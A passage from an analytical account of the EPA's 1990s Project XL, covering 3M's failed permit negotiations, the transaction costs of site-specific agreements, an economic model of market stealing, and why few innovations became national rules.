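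The following week Ronchak, who coordinated the project for the state, proposed a compromise in *Letter from Andrew Ronchak to Fred Hanson* (1996). The state would compare 3M's emissions in the previous year with 90 per cent of what state and federal rules would have allowed, and then decide whether to amend the permit. 3M also agreed to move its main promises from the final project agreement into the enforceable permit. But the comparison still used allowable emissions, and a poor result would only have led the state to consider amending the permit, whereas the EPA wanted a condition that 3M could violate.

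3M feared that under such a condition it could keep its emissions below both caps and still break the law, if a calculation showed that it would have emitted less under the ordinary rules. It would also need to keep enough records to run that calculation. The company had joined Project XL to get away from the ordinary rules, but it now expected to work under both those rules and the project's.

The state's advisory committee, the Pilot Project Committee, agreed with 3M. Its members, including Wiessner, came from business, universities, law and engineering firms, the attorney general's office and two environmental groups. Their *Letter from MPCA Stakeholders to Fred Hanson, et al* proposed three ways to judge performance: total emissions falling while production rose, emissions per unit of production falling, or emissions staying well below what the ordinary rules would allow. They wanted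 to apply these criteria in hindsight because nobody could foresee how the plant would change. They believed their own oversight would protect the public better than any wording in the permit.

The EPA would have had to trust a volunteer committee that could not compel 3M to do anything. The members were well informed and had toured the plant, but their approach would have left the public with little recourse if the results were disappointing.

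### Trading one pollutant for another

Like Intel's caps, 3M's would have limited the combined weight of different chemicals, so a falling total could hide a shift to more toxic ones. Suppose a plant emits 90 tons of a mild solvent and 10 tons of one that is 100 times as toxic. The next year it emits 60 tons of the mild solvent and 20 of the toxic one. Its total has fallen from 100 tons to 80, but weighted by toxicity, its emissions have risen from the equivalent of 1,090 tons of the mild solvent to 2,060.

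NRDC found a version of this problem in 3M's draft permit. The cap on hazardous pollutants covered all 189 chemicals on the federal list, including 48 halogenated organic compounds. Some chemicals in this family are especially toxic and long-lasting. The plant had reported releasing none of those 48, so NRDC asked why it needed permission to start. An EPA air specialist similarly warned in an internal memo that if the agreement treated all pollutants as equal, a factory might offset ten pounds of benzene, which causes cancer, by cutting ten pounds of methane.

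As a safeguard, 3M promised to keep its toxic emissions within limits that the Minnesota Department of Health had proposed to protect people nearby. EPA staff thought the existing plant would be very safe even at the proposed cap, with an estimated risk below one in ten million, but they could not say the same about products 3M had not yet chosen to make. NRDC added that the company's risk assessment assumed no other toxic pollution in the air and appeared to ignore chemicals that build up in living things. The dispute was mainly about what the permit would allow later.

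Trades between air and water are harder still to judge. A ton of solvent in the air and a ton of waste in a river harm different people and wildlife, so subtracting one from the other does not show whether the environment has improved. Anheuser-Busch proposed one agreement that would cover its brewery in Jacksonville, Florida, along with a local power station and water and sewage plants, and let them trade emissions. Steinzor was willing to allow such trades, but she wanted companies to produce scientific evidence that each one was worthwhile and to count pollutants separately instead of adding them into classes. She thought a study of health risks to the neighbours would not be enough, because it would miss damage to ecosystems and to people farther away.

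### The comparable actions test

By 19 September, 3M was returning to ordinary permitting, and the Pilot Project Committee (1996) wrote to the head of the EPA, Carol Browner, asking her to reconsider. Talks continued, and in October the agency offered 3M a way to average its hazardous emissions under the new rule for magnetic tape (Kessler, 1996, *Proposed Averaging System for Magnetic Tape MACT*). The larger dispute now centred on the comparable actions test, or comparative actions test, which was meant to turn the EPA's definition into a calculation.

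The test applied to each emission source in the factory separately. Whenever 3M changed a source or a new rule took effect, the company would estimate how much the source would have emitted under the ordinary rules and compare that with its actual emissions. The source would receive a credit if it had emitted less and a debit if it had emitted more. 3M's permit would require the credits to exceed the debits across the site.

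The parties found that the result depended on whether they calculated the comparison separately for each product or used an average for the whole production line. In a hypothetical example, a coating line under the ordinary rules would emit 2 tons for each batch of plain tape and 6 tons for each batch of heavy tape. It used to make equal amounts of both, so its average was 4 tons per batch. This year it made nine batches of plain tape and one of heavy tape, and it emitted 30 tons. Calculated product by product, emissions under the ordinary rules would have been 24 tons, so the line has a debit of 6 tons. Using the old average, they would have been 40 tons, so it has a credit of 10 tons.

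3M was about to replace the products made in half of its Hutchinson site, so the choice of method could decide whether it was obeying the law. The choice would have mattered less at a factory with a stable range of products. In July the EPA had also suggested that the comparison should assume, with limited exceptions, that every physical change to the plant would have triggered a full permit review. Its staff acknowledged that this was "a much tougher test than would really apply".

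The method also undid much of the benefit of the agreement, because 3M had to keep applying the ordinary rules to every source on paper while following its new permit in practice. The more 3M used its flexibility, the less the real factory would resemble the hypothetical one it was compared with. A regulator would face a similar problem in estimating how an AI model that changes every few months would have behaved under rules its developer never followed.

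The parties worked on the test for about four months. EPA's *3M*, an index of the project's papers, lists a document on how to enforce the test, dated 13 December 1996. 3M withdrew that month, saying it needed certainty and had to move new products into the plant quickly.

### Who was right?

The EPA was right not to accept the cap as proof of better performance. Wiessner reports that the plant later emitted 2,167 tons of solvent in 1996, 1,847 in 1997, 800 in 1998 and 714 in 1999. By 1999, the proposed cap would have been more than six times 3M's emissions without a special agreement. Supporters could fairly reply that they had always expected a wide margin in the early years and had relied more on tracking emissions against production. But they had also argued that the cap would drive innovation, and a limit that high would have put no pressure on the company in those years.

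3M was also right that the EPA's test was a poor basis for legal liability, because it required the company to guarantee the result of a calculation that the parties could not define. The agency did have a duty to protect the public at least as well as the Clean Air Act would, and one of its staff had reported legal advice that replacing the waste rules with a site-wide programme was defensible but "highly risky". The agency had also considered a simpler fallback, which was to cap smog-forming and other common pollutants at their recent actual levels and review any change that would push emissions above those levels. That would have denied 3M credit for its past cuts and brought back some of the delay the company wanted to avoid, but both sides would have known what the permit required.

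The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, where Wiessner worked, thought the state had lost a valuable experiment. The Center would have accepted some risk in return for public reporting on the internet, limits on lines that had been exempt because of their age, and a test of whether flexibility encourages cleaner production. Some other local environmentalists were glad the talks had failed, because they suspected 3M of gaming the system. The Center's case is strongest on information, because the ordinary rules did not require 3M to report its emissions per unit of product. Without that measure, it was harder for the public to tell whether the later fall in emissions came from cleaner methods or from the closure of old lines.

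In April 1997 the EPA published a three-step definition of superior performance. The agency would estimate the environmental outcome without the project, check that the project would do at least as well, and then use figures and qualitative evidence to decide whether it would do enough better to count as superior. Later applicants at least knew what the EPA would ask, but the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency told the state legislature that the new guidance greatly limited the president's original high-jump idea and left much less room for innovation.

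## Why did so few firms take part in Project XL?

Few firms joined Project XL because a company had to spend several hundred thousand dollars, and often several years, before it knew whether the EPA would accept its terms. Companies spent more on dealing with the EPA than on meetings with neighbours and environmental groups, which many critics had expected to be the expensive part. The most inventive proposals, which the programme existed to test, tended to cost the most.

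The EPA received fewer than 12 proposals a year during Project XL's first four years and approved fewer than five a year during its first five, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Beyond Compliance* (2001), the proceedings of an EPA workshop. Other EPA schemes attracted far more interest. Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* cites the agency's estimate that more than 7,000 companies, local governments and other organisations had joined its voluntary and negotiated programmes by 1998. The comparison is loose because many of those programmes required little more than a pledge, but it suggests that companies were willing to work with the agency when the commitment was small.

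### What an agreement cost

In *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations*, Blackman and Mazurek (2001) measured the transaction costs of early projects, which are the time and money spent reaching an agreement, excluding the cost of carrying it out. In autumn 1998 they telephoned one representative of each of 11 companies and one official at each EPA regional office that had handled the proposals. The companies were Berry, Hadco, IBM, Imation, Intel, Lucent, Merck, Molex, Weyerhaeuser, 3M and OSi-Witco, whose West Virginia plant later belonged to Crompton. All had applied in the programme's first six months, so they were the most likely to have finished negotiating.

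An agreement cost $460,000 on average, of which the company spent $350,000 and the EPA regional office spent $110,000. The median was higher, at $540,000, so a few cheap projects pulled the average down. The researchers counted legal fees and staff time but not new pollution equipment, and they did not try to measure what EPA headquarters, local regulators or stakeholders spent, so the true cost of an agreement was higher than these figures.

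Accounts of the survey give different costs per firm. The abstracts of the 2001 article and the working paper, *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (1999), both put the average at "over $450,000 per firm". That is almost certainly the $460,000 total, which Krupnick and colleagues describe as a cost per project. The EPA bore about a quarter of it, leaving about $350,000 for the firm. Blackman and Boyd, citing the same survey, give about $325,000 per firm, excluding pollution equipment. The $350,000 figure also excludes equipment, so that can't explain the difference. A typical company's own cost was probably between $325,000 and $350,000.

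Whether negotiating an agreement cost too much depended on what the company stood to gain. Blackman and Boyd describe three reasons why firms volunteer for agreements with regulators: to head off or shape future rules, to win customers who will pay more for greener goods, and to cut production costs. Project XL relied mainly on the hope of lower costs. For Intel, the cost of negotiating was small compared with the cost of the permit delays it hoped to avoid. Ortho-McNeil, which joined later with a much narrower request, calculated that it saved $105,000 in 2000. At that rate, it would have needed more than three years to recover what the average company in the survey spent.

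*Firms' Choice of Regulatory Instruments to Reduce Pollution* (Delmas and Marcus, 2003) compares the transaction costs of ordinary regulation, market-based schemes and negotiated agreements, and similarly proposes that the best choice depends on the firm's strategy. A long negotiation may be worthwhile for a company that changes its products every few months, if it speeds up everything afterwards, but probably not for one that makes the same product for ten years.

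Blackman told the Environmental Law Institute workshop that 40 per cent of the firms in the survey would not take part again. That is a poor result among volunteers, although he pointed out that the earliest firms had faced high costs. Every company in the sample had applied, so their answers can't show directly why others stayed away, only what a cautious company would have heard if it had asked them.

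### Why the EPA cost companies more than the neighbours did

Blackman and Mazurek asked each company what share of its costs arose at each stage of the negotiation. They divided the sample into six high-cost and five low-cost projects. The table gives the average shares, in per cent.

| Stage | All 11 companies | Six high-cost | Five low-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first proposal | 18.6 | 5.0 | 35.0 |
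| Negotiating with stakeholders | 20.2 | 16.2 | 25.0 |
| Dealing with local regulators | 13.4 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Dealing with the EPA regional office | 22.5 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| Obtaining final EPA approval | 24.4 | 37.5 | 8.6 |
| Other | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

Across the sample, companies attributed about 47 per cent of their costs to the EPA and 20 per cent to stakeholders. Most of that difference comes from the expensive projects, where the EPA accounted for 62 per cent of costs. In the cheap projects, the EPA accounted for about 29 per cent, only slightly more than stakeholders did, and writing the proposal cost more than either.

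The researchers then asked everyone to pick the two most important causes of high costs from a list of ten possible causes. Six of the 11 companies chose poor coordination among EPA offices, and five chose the unclear meaning of "superior environmental performance." Companies have an obvious motive to blame the regulator, but the EPA's own regional staff gave similar answers. Of the 12 officials (Hadco had dealt with two offices), five chose poor coordination and four chose the unclear standard. Only one company and none of the officials chose the design of the stakeholder process.

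The survey may still understate how much stakeholders added to the cost. It left out stakeholders' own time, such as the unpaid evenings residents near Intel's plant gave up. National environmental groups also pressed the EPA directly, as NRDC did over 3M's cap, and a company might have recorded the resulting months of argument as time spent dealing with the EPA. One company and two regional officials named opposition from national groups as a main cause.

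Wiessner counted at least five organisations within the EPA that had to consider each project. Each had staff, middle managers and senior managers with their own priorities, so the agency could be slow even when nobody objected. Daniel Fiorino, an EPA policy official, was fairly hopeful at the workshop because he thought that if many of the costs came from inside the agency, the agency could reduce them.

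Spence and Gopalakrishnan offer a less hopeful explanation in *Bargaining Theory and Regulatory Reform*. They argue that people bargaining over a reform that could benefit everyone tend to treat it as a contest and use their vetoes to extract further concessions. The company, the EPA and the state each had a veto, so better coordination would not have removed the temptation to hold out. The talks with 3M fit both explanations, because the EPA's standard was unsettled and neither side would give way.

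### Why ambitious proposals cost more

Blackman and Mazurek compared the expensive and cheap projects on 23 characteristics of the companies, plants, agreements and negotiations. They concluded that the difference in cost was due to the complexity of the proposal, not the type of company or plant.

All six high-cost companies wanted either a cap on the plant's air emissions, in place of repeated permit reviews, or a single agreement covering several plants. The low-cost companies made narrower requests. None asked for a cap, and only Hadco's proposal covered more than one plant. Hadco and Molex wanted the EPA to stop classifying their wastewater sludge as hazardous, IBM wanted to treat its wastewater differently, Berry wanted to combine its permits, and OSi-Witco wanted to postpone new technology standards for hazardous waste.

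Unlike a sludge exemption, a cap requires the parties to decide how high to set it, whether the plant may trade one pollutant for another, how often to review the permit and how to monitor compliance. For the Hutchinson plant, 3M and the EPA spent months on such questions and never agreed.

The evidence for this conclusion is only suggestive. With just 11 projects, the researchers could not use regression, the usual statistical method for separating several causes, and a search through 23 characteristics may turn up a pattern by chance. Companies that often changed their products may also have spent more because they had the most to gain from a cap, which gave them reason to keep paying when others would have given up. But the split between the two groups is almost complete and the explanation is plausible, so Blackman and Mazurek are probably right.

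They also thought that the complex proposals were generally the most innovative, so companies paid the most for the experiments likely to teach the EPA the most. Smaller firms were also at a disadvantage because they had to pay the same kinds of costs from smaller budgets. Blackman and Boyd report that six of the first eight companies to carry out agreements were among the top three in their industries by market share.

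### Andersen and U.S. Filter

Even a modest proposal could take years to approve. Andersen, which makes windows and patio doors in Bayport, Minnesota, ended up seeking relief from only two federal rules. Wiessner, a member of its stakeholder group, estimated that the process would have taken more than four years by the time Andersen received its permit, which she expected in summer 2001. She blamed the EPA's internal reviews for most of the delay, though Andersen added to it by being slow to share information that it feared regulators might use against it. The programme depended on both sides being frank, but years of adversarial regulation had taught them to be careful.

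The survey's finding about complexity does not fully explain Andersen's experience, because the company's request was small but still took years. The subject of a request may also have mattered. Wiessner found that relief from Clean Air Act rules was by far the hardest kind to obtain, and all six expensive projects in the survey involved air pollution, although two of the cheap ones did too.

U.S. Filter, which recycles hazardous waste in Roseville, proposed two projects, one to recover and reuse water and the other to recover hydrochloric acid. While the company waited for the EPA, the main customer for the acid project bought its own treatment equipment. The acid project no longer made economic sense, so U.S. Filter dropped it.

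The water project survived, but three months before the parties signed, U.S. Filter learned that the EPA would approve it only for customers in Minnesota. The company had understood all along that it could serve customers nationwide. The EPA had objected early on to the open-ended list of customers and had suggested starting with a limited number of firms before extending the idea to the whole state. Wiessner attributed the confusion to poor communication. Neighbours played little part in it. The plant stood in an industrial park, and the company struggled to find residents to join its stakeholder group.

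These were the only other corporate proposals left in Minnesota after 3M withdrew. Wiessner thought 3M's failure had sent "a chilling message" to the state's businesses, because a smaller company could hardly expect to succeed where one of Minnesota's largest had failed.

Delays were common elsewhere too. In December 1999, 16 projects were waiting for final approval. Two had waited more than four years, three more than three years and five more than a year. Approvals then sped up, though more than half of the eventual agreements were not with individual companies. Blackman and Mazurek did not survey the later projects, but they expected that revised procedures had lowered the costs. They thought the complexity of proposals and dealings with the EPA would remain the main sources of expense.

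### Citizen suits and the missing statute

A company that reached a deal with the EPA still had to consider "citizen suits", the private lawsuits against polluters that many federal environmental laws allow. According to Fortune (2026), these suits have won millions of dollars from heavily polluting oil and gas operations and ensured that Flint, Michigan, would remove its lead pipes. In August 2026 opponents were arguing in four federal cases, with the Trump administration's support, that Congress should never have given citizens this power. But companies in the 1990s had to assume that a court would hear such a suit.

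It is hard to say how many companies the risk of citizen suits kept away, because Blackman and Mazurek's list of ten causes did not include it. The closest item was the EPA's lack of statutory authority, which two companies and four regional officials chose. 3M did not object to citizen suits in principle, since the bill it drafted for Congress kept them as one way to enforce its special permits. 3M's main legal worry was the EPA's test of better performance.

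The legal risk added to the work, because a company that wanted a cap usually needed a new permit or a site-specific rule to protect it. Hadco, Molex and OSi-Witco could use waivers in existing regulations, and all three had cheap projects. But Weyerhaeuser also relied on an existing waiver, and its project was expensive, so the legal route does not fully explain the difference in cost.

Minnesota's experience suggests that a new statute alone would not have solved the problem. In April 1996 the state gave its pollution agency the power to waive state rules for Project XL permits, but the agency had not issued any such permits when Wiessner published her account. This is only a partial test of what an act of Congress might have done, because a state law could not waive federal rules.

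Minnesota had more success when it stayed within existing law. Its 1993 permit for 3M's tape plant in St Paul capped the plant's emissions without waiving any federal rule. The state agency estimated that the permit had saved its staff more than 700 hours and 3M more than 1,530. A company that could get this much flexibility from its state had little reason to apply to Project XL.

### What would happen if many firms joined?

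Blackman and Boyd used an economic model to study whether society would gain if regulators offered such deals throughout an industry. In the model, a company pays a fixed cost to negotiate and gets lower production costs in return, provided that its environmental performance does not get worse. When a monopoly joins, society always gains, because the monopoly joins only if its profit rises, and its lower costs lead it to sell more at a lower price. When two firms compete, whether society gains depends on which of them gets the deal.

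Suppose two firms sell the same product, and its price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs the strong firm 20 to make and the weak firm 55. Each firm chooses its most profitable output given what its rival produces. To find it, the firm subtracts its own unit cost and its rival's output from 100, then halves the result. When both firms do this, each produces (100 − twice its own unit cost + its rival's unit cost) ÷ 3, and its profit is the square of its output.

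Now the regulator offers a deal to only the weak firm, and that firm's unit cost falls from 55 to 52. The table shows the effect before any negotiating costs. Consumer surplus is what buyers would be willing to pay minus what they actually pay.

| | Weak firm's cost is 55 | Weak firm's cost is 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong firm's output | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| Weak firm's output | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Price | 58.3 | 57.3 |
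| Strong firm's profit | 1,469.4 | 1,393.8 |
| Weak firm's profit | 11.1 | 28.4 |
| Consumer surplus | 868.1 | 910.2 |

Society ends up about 16 worse off, because buyers gain about 42 while the firms' combined profit falls by about 58. The weak firm now sells some goods that the strong firm used to make for less than half the cost, a shift economists call "market stealing". Total output rises by one unit, which is worth about 58 to a buyer, but total production costs rise by 74. The weak firm would still volunteer if negotiating the deal cost it less than about 17.

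This calculation leaves out any gain to the environment. Society would still benefit if that gain were worth more than 16 plus the cost of negotiating. Blackman and Boyd also assumed a negligible environmental gain in their example. The weak firm pays 50 to negotiate and its unit cost falls from 60 to 53, while its rival's stays at 30. Total welfare drops by 58, from 1,794 to 1,736. The negotiating cost accounts for 50 of that loss and the distortion of competition for the other 8.

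Market stealing was probably not a serious problem in Project XL, because most of the early participants were market leaders and therefore likely to be efficient. Krupnick and colleagues looked for evidence of harm to competition but made little progress, partly because fewer than 20 projects were under way at the time of their survey. A regulator could avoid market stealing by dealing only with the strongest firms, but that would be hard to defend politically and might drive smaller competitors out of business.

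High negotiating costs, including the company time an agency wastes, also reduce the environmental improvement a regulator can ask for in return. If the weak firm must spend 10 to negotiate, its unit cost has to fall by about 1.9 before the deal is worthwhile. If it must spend 50, the cost has to fall by about 6.7. Suppose that relief from the ordinary rules would save the firm 8 a unit. The regulator could then demand cleaner production costing up to 6.1 a unit in the first case, but only 1.3 in the second.

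In the model, companies also have a reason to let a competitor go first. Suppose the strong firm negotiates a deal that lowers its unit cost from 20 to 17. Its profit rises by about 157 if it alone gets the saving, but by only 78 if the regulator gives its rival the same saving free. If negotiating costs 100, the firm will join only if its rival doesn't get the saving too. Blackman and Boyd found that, under some conditions, no offer can persuade a firm to join if its rival will get the same saving free. Even when the regulator offers both firms the same terms and makes each bear its own costs, sometimes only one accepts, because a cost saving is worth less to a firm whose rival has it too.

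The EPA had promised from the start to spread successful ideas to other firms, and Blackman and Boyd thought it "perhaps no accident" that the programme had trouble attracting participants. They had no direct evidence that the promise deterred firms, and the survey had asked companies about their costs, not about their fear of helping competitors. Andrew King, a management researcher at New York University, told the Environmental Law Institute workshop that firms that move second often do better, but that a pioneer may be able to set a template that suits it better than it suits its competitors.

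## Why did the EPA learn so little that it could apply to other firms?

The EPA changed some national rules with the help of Project XL, but it based those changes mainly on companies' engineering data and on what came up in negotiations, and seldom on measured results. By the end of 2000 it had catalogued more than 70 innovations, about four of which had become general rules or policies. The projects also had no comparison group, so when a plant did well under its agreement, the EPA could not tell from that what the same flexibility would do elsewhere.

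The EPA had planned to learn much more that it could apply to other firms. In an April 1997 Federal Register notice, it called wider use of the ideas "the ultimate objective of Project XL".

### What crossed into the general rules

One of the clearest changes came from 3M's failed proposal. A 1994 rule limited hazardous emissions from factories that make magnetic tape. 3M gave the EPA data showing that an uncontrolled solvent storage tank emitted about as much as an uncontrolled vessel for mixing coatings. According to the EPA, other manufacturers also supplied data. The agency then allowed factories to leave some tanks or vessels uncontrolled if they captured more of the vapour from their coating lines, and it listed 25 permitted combinations. The agency used a "direct final rule", a shortcut for changes it expects nobody to oppose. Nobody objected, and the amendment took effect in June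 1999.

The Weyerhaeuser project influenced a much bigger rule, which the EPA issued in 1998 for air and water pollution from pulp and paper mills. It let mills use the same alternative to vent controls that Weyerhaeuser had negotiated in Georgia. It also offered them extra time and fewer inspections if they accepted stricter limits on their wastewater. The EPA expected the rule to cut toxic air emissions from the country's mills by 59 per cent, and it quoted that figure when describing what Project XL had achieved, although the figure was for the whole rule. To credit Project XL with any of the reduction, the EPA would have needed to know how many mills chose the new options and what they would have done without them.

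Lund reports a smaller change for drug factories. After negotiating Merck's permit, the EPA wrote limited advance approval for some production changes into its 1998 air rules for the industry.

The fourth change concerned debris from removing old lead paint. The ordinary rules required extensive testing of the debris and disposal in expensive hazardous-waste landfills. Lead Safe Boston, a city programme that removed lead paint from homes, asked to treat the debris as household waste, which can go to a well-built municipal landfill. The agency adopted this as national policy in summer 2000, according to EPA's *Project XL 2000 Comprehensive Report* (2000).

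In all four cases the EPA made its change before the project had produced much evidence. Weyerhaeuser signed its agreement in January 1997 and Merck in December 1997. The Boston project was less than a year old, and 3M's never began. The changes may still have been sensible, since a regulator can check how much vapour escapes from a tank without running an experiment. But none followed the sequence the EPA had promised, which was to test an idea at one site, measure the result and then extend it to everyone.

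### How many innovations became general?

The EPA's 2000 report highlighted 11 national changes that projects had influenced or might influence. The table also includes the rule for drug factories and shows the status of each change at the end of 2000.

| Change to the general rules | Project | Position at the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| More ways for pulp mills to comply | Weyerhaeuser | In force from 1998 |
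| Advance approval of some changes at drug factories | Merck | In force from 1998 |
| Trade-offs between tanks and coating lines at tape factories | 3M's proposal | In force from 1999 |
| Lead-paint debris allowed in municipal landfills | Lead Safe Boston | Policy issued in 2000 |
| Caps on a whole plant's air emissions | Intel, Merck, Weyerhaeuser, Imation, Andersen | Rule expected in 2001 |
| Quicker revision of air permits | Intel | Rule in preparation |
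| Guidance on flexible air permits | Intel, Merck, Imation | In preparation |
| Vent controls at chemical plants | Crompton | Rule expected in 2001 |
| Wastewater limits by weight | Steele County, Minnesota | Proposed in 1999 |
| Central collection of utilities' hazardous waste | New York State | Under consideration |
| Recovery of metals from plating waste | U.S. Filter | Under consideration |
| Landfills that recirculate liquid to speed decay | Four landfill projects | Awaiting data |

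Four of the 12 changes were in force. The EPA had chosen the 12 to illustrate its progress, so a few others may also have been in force, but most of the 70 or more innovations remained at their original sites or had not started. The total was also inflated by seven entries that described how the agency ran Project XL itself, including its manuals, project teams and screening of applicants.

The count at the end of 2000 understates the eventual effect, because the EPA made several of the pending changes later. It adopted plant-wide caps in December 2002 and the wastewater change in 2005. In 2008 it issued a national rule for university laboratories, which had been the subject of a project run by three New England universities.

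Even so, it is hard to say how much the projects' results influenced these later rules. The EPA cited Steele County in its 1999 wastewater proposal, before the county's project was under way. The reason for limiting the weight of copper instead of its concentration can be shown by arithmetic, without a pilot project. A factory that discharges 10 grams of copper in 10,000 litres of water produces wastewater with 1 milligram of copper per litre. If it saves half the water, the concentration doubles and may exceed the limit, although the factory releases no more copper than before. A limit on weight removes this penalty for saving water.

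Plant-wide caps had the most evidence behind them, because five companies tried them. The idea predated Project XL, since Minnesota had given 3M's St Paul factory such a cap in 1993, but the project showed that different kinds of plant could operate under one.

### Why good results proved so little

*Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) defines a programme's effect as the change that would not have occurred without it. Ideally, a researcher would observe the same plant over the same period both with and without the programme. In practice, the researcher can observe only one and has to estimate the other, usually from similar plants that did not take part.

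Accounting for differences between the places being compared can change a study's conclusion. Bennear and Coglianese describe a study by the economist Michael Greenstone of counties that faced stricter rules because their air failed the national standard for sulphur dioxide. Sulphur dioxide fell faster in those counties than elsewhere, which suggests that the rules worked. But when Greenstone accounted for differences in income, employment and population, he found only a small effect that was generally too weak to distinguish from chance.

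Voluntary programmes are also hard to evaluate, because the managers who join may care more about pollution than those who don't. Suppose plants with committed managers would cut their emissions by 15 per cent over five years without any programme, and other plants would cut theirs by 5 per cent. If the committed managers join a programme that adds 3 percentage points, their plants' emissions fall by 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere. Anyone who simply compares the two groups would credit the programme with 13 points instead of 3. Researchers can adjust for a plant's size or age, but they usually have no measure of how much its managers care.

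Project XL's participants were visibly different from other firms. Many were leaders in their industries, and the EPA turned away companies that were under criminal investigation or had an open enforcement case on the same subject. The EPA explained in *From Pilot to Practice* (1999) that it let Weyerhaeuser's mill certify its compliance only once a year partly because the mill had met all its discharge limits for ten years. The arrangement may have been safe there, but the EPA could infer little from that about a mill with a patchy record. A regulator would face the same difficulty if it tried lighter reporting with the AI developers that had the best safety records and then had to decide whether to offer it to the rest.

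Intel hoped to extend its emissions caps to plants in Texas and Massachusetts, and the EPA could have compared Chandler with those plants while they still had ordinary permits. Finding a match for every project would have been much harder, because the 51 agreements covered sites as different as chip factories, landfills and egg farms.

Most projects also changed several things at once. The EPA divided its own work into seven functions and listed Weyerhaeuser's innovations under six of them. The mill received emissions caps, an alternative air rule and simpler reporting. It also introduced a new environmental management system while modernising its pulp production. When its solid waste fell, nobody could tell how much was due to the flexibility and how much to the new equipment.

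Another weakness was that the parties negotiated each project's baseline separately. According to Lund, the EPA was flexible about which years it used for Weyerhaeuser's baseline, so the company could take credit for some earlier voluntary measures. 3M had wanted the same kind of credit, but it and the EPA never agreed on how much. A reduction of 100 tons could therefore mean different things at different plants, yet the EPA added such figures together.

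The EPA's totals for emissions reductions were unreliable. In its 2000 report, the agency credited five sponsors with eliminating 31,775 tons of common air pollutants between 1997 and 2000. In its December 2001 report, it credited 19 sponsors, including the same five, with eliminating 28,319 tons between 1997 and 2001. A cumulative reduction should not shrink when it covers another year and 14 more sponsors. The EPA may have changed its baselines or corrected an error, or some of the additional sponsors may have emitted more than their baselines. Whatever the reason, a rule-writer could not have used either figure to predict the effect of extending the same flexibility to an industry.

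### What one chemical plant could show

One of the better measured projects was at a chemical plant in Sistersville, West Virginia, which Witco owned at the time and Crompton later took over. The EPA postponed a rule that would have required Witco to control the vapour from two wastewater ponds, which let the company put off spending about $2 million on pollution controls for several years. In return, Witco installed an incinerator on a production unit that released methanol and other organic chemicals, and looked for ways to produce less waste.

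The incinerator destroyed at least 98 per cent of the organic compounds that passed through it. This is a useful engineering result because other plants with similar vents could expect similar equipment to work for them too.

The result does not show how much cleaner the plant was than it would have been under the ordinary rules. The EPA argued that Witco could have replaced the ponds with open tanks, which the postponed rule did not cover, and that emissions would then not have fallen at all. That was possible, but Witco might have controlled emissions from the ponds instead. The agency was also preparing a rule that would probably require a similar incinerator, and it acknowledged that the project would be superior only until that rule took effect.

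Some invented numbers show how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose the incinerator removes 98 tons of vapour a year, and controls on the ponds would have removed 40. If Witco would otherwise have switched to open tanks, the agreement removes an extra 98 tons a year. If it would have controlled the ponds, the agreement removes an extra 58. If the new rule requires the incinerator after three years, the total benefit stops growing then, at either 294 tons or 174. Measuring the incinerator more accurately would not show which total is right.

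The EPA reported that Witco, while looking for ways to reduce waste, had identified possible savings of $636,000 a year, mostly from options it had not yet paid to carry out. A company has good reason to look for such savings even without an agreement. The project may have prompted Witco to look sooner, but one plant's accounts can't show whether it did, or whether other chemical companies would respond in the same way.

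### Who could turn a result into a rule?

Lund managed Project XL from the EPA's reinvention office, while the offices for air, water and waste wrote the rules. Her staff could give those offices evidence and try to persuade them. According to Lund, when the EPA and a state agreed to negotiate a project, they also indicated that they were willing to use the approach more broadly if it succeeded. But they did not set a result or a date that would oblige anyone to propose a new rule. In 1999, four years after the launch, the EPA still planned to consult interested groups about which innovations it should adopt.

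Lund pointed out that the lack of a special statute had one advantage. If a project worked under existing law, the EPA could extend it under the same law without going back to Congress. The changes for pulp mills and tape factories support this argument. But without a special statute, the EPA could never test an idea that went beyond existing law.

In practice, many proposals became even narrower. Wiessner thought Andersen's experience confirmed that the EPA was not ready to try much beyond what the existing system allowed. The 1997 guidance encouraged narrow proposals by favouring projects with a close link between the flexibility a company wanted and the environmental benefit it offered. Such projects were easier to approve and, like the one for lead-paint debris, easier to copy. But the EPA could not learn from them whether a plant would do better under a single agreement covering air,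 water and waste, which was one of the larger questions behind the programme.

The EPA's demand for superior performance also conflicted with the purpose of an experiment. An experiment is most informative when nobody knows how it will turn out, but the agency wanted 3M to guarantee a good result before starting. The EPA had a serious reason for this, since people living near a plant would suffer if an experiment failed and had not volunteered for it. In a separate agreement with the states, the agency reasoned that a community should get some extra environmental benefit in return for allowing an uncertain experiment.

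The EPA did sometimes accept the risk. Georgia-Pacific wanted to recover chemicals from pulp waste at its mill in Big Island, Virginia, by turning the waste into gas instead of burning it. Nobody had done this on a commercial scale, and the EPA acknowledged that it might not work as well as expected. The agency agreed to exempt the mill from new emission requirements while the company tested the process. The EPA could set clear terms because the uncertainty concerned one piece of technology, whereas 3M had asked for freedom to make products it had not yet chosen.

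The EPA tried each idea at only one or two sites, so a chance event at one site could end the test. Less than a year after the juice maker Berry began work on its combined permit, the food company Cargill took over running the plant and showed little interest in the project. The EPA and Florida ended the agreement in June 1999, before Berry had applied for the permit. The agency could write up the preparations as a case study, but it never found out whether the permit would have worked.

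The EPA also didn't know the full cost of the experiments. Blackman and Mazurek had not measured spending at its headquarters, where much of the review took place. Without that figure, the agency could not tell whether negotiating with another hundred firms would cost less than writing one new rule.

### Outside reviews and the EPA's reply

GAO, which had reviewed the programme in 1997, returned to the subject in January 2002 and interviewed state environmental officials. Project XL was one of the main routes by which states sought the EPA's approval for new approaches. Officials in most states said they had faced significant difficulties in submitting proposals, including resistance within their own agencies. Some ideas were therefore probably dropped before they reached the EPA, which limited what it could choose from.

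Lund also cited the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on how to run their agencies. She thought its 1995 and 1997 reports had reached conclusions very similar to Project XL. That supports the original design, but the reports proposed reforms and could not show whether the projects worked.

Lund and her colleagues replied to critics that Project XL had changed how the agency operated. The EPA created a council of senior managers to settle disputes between offices and formed project teams of air, water and waste staff. Its method of checking applicants' compliance records became a model for its other voluntary programmes. The agency also expected new negotiations to take six months to a year, down from two years or more. As evidence, it pointed to the redevelopment of the Atlantic Steel site in Atlanta, where the parties signed the first part of an agreement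 after eight months.

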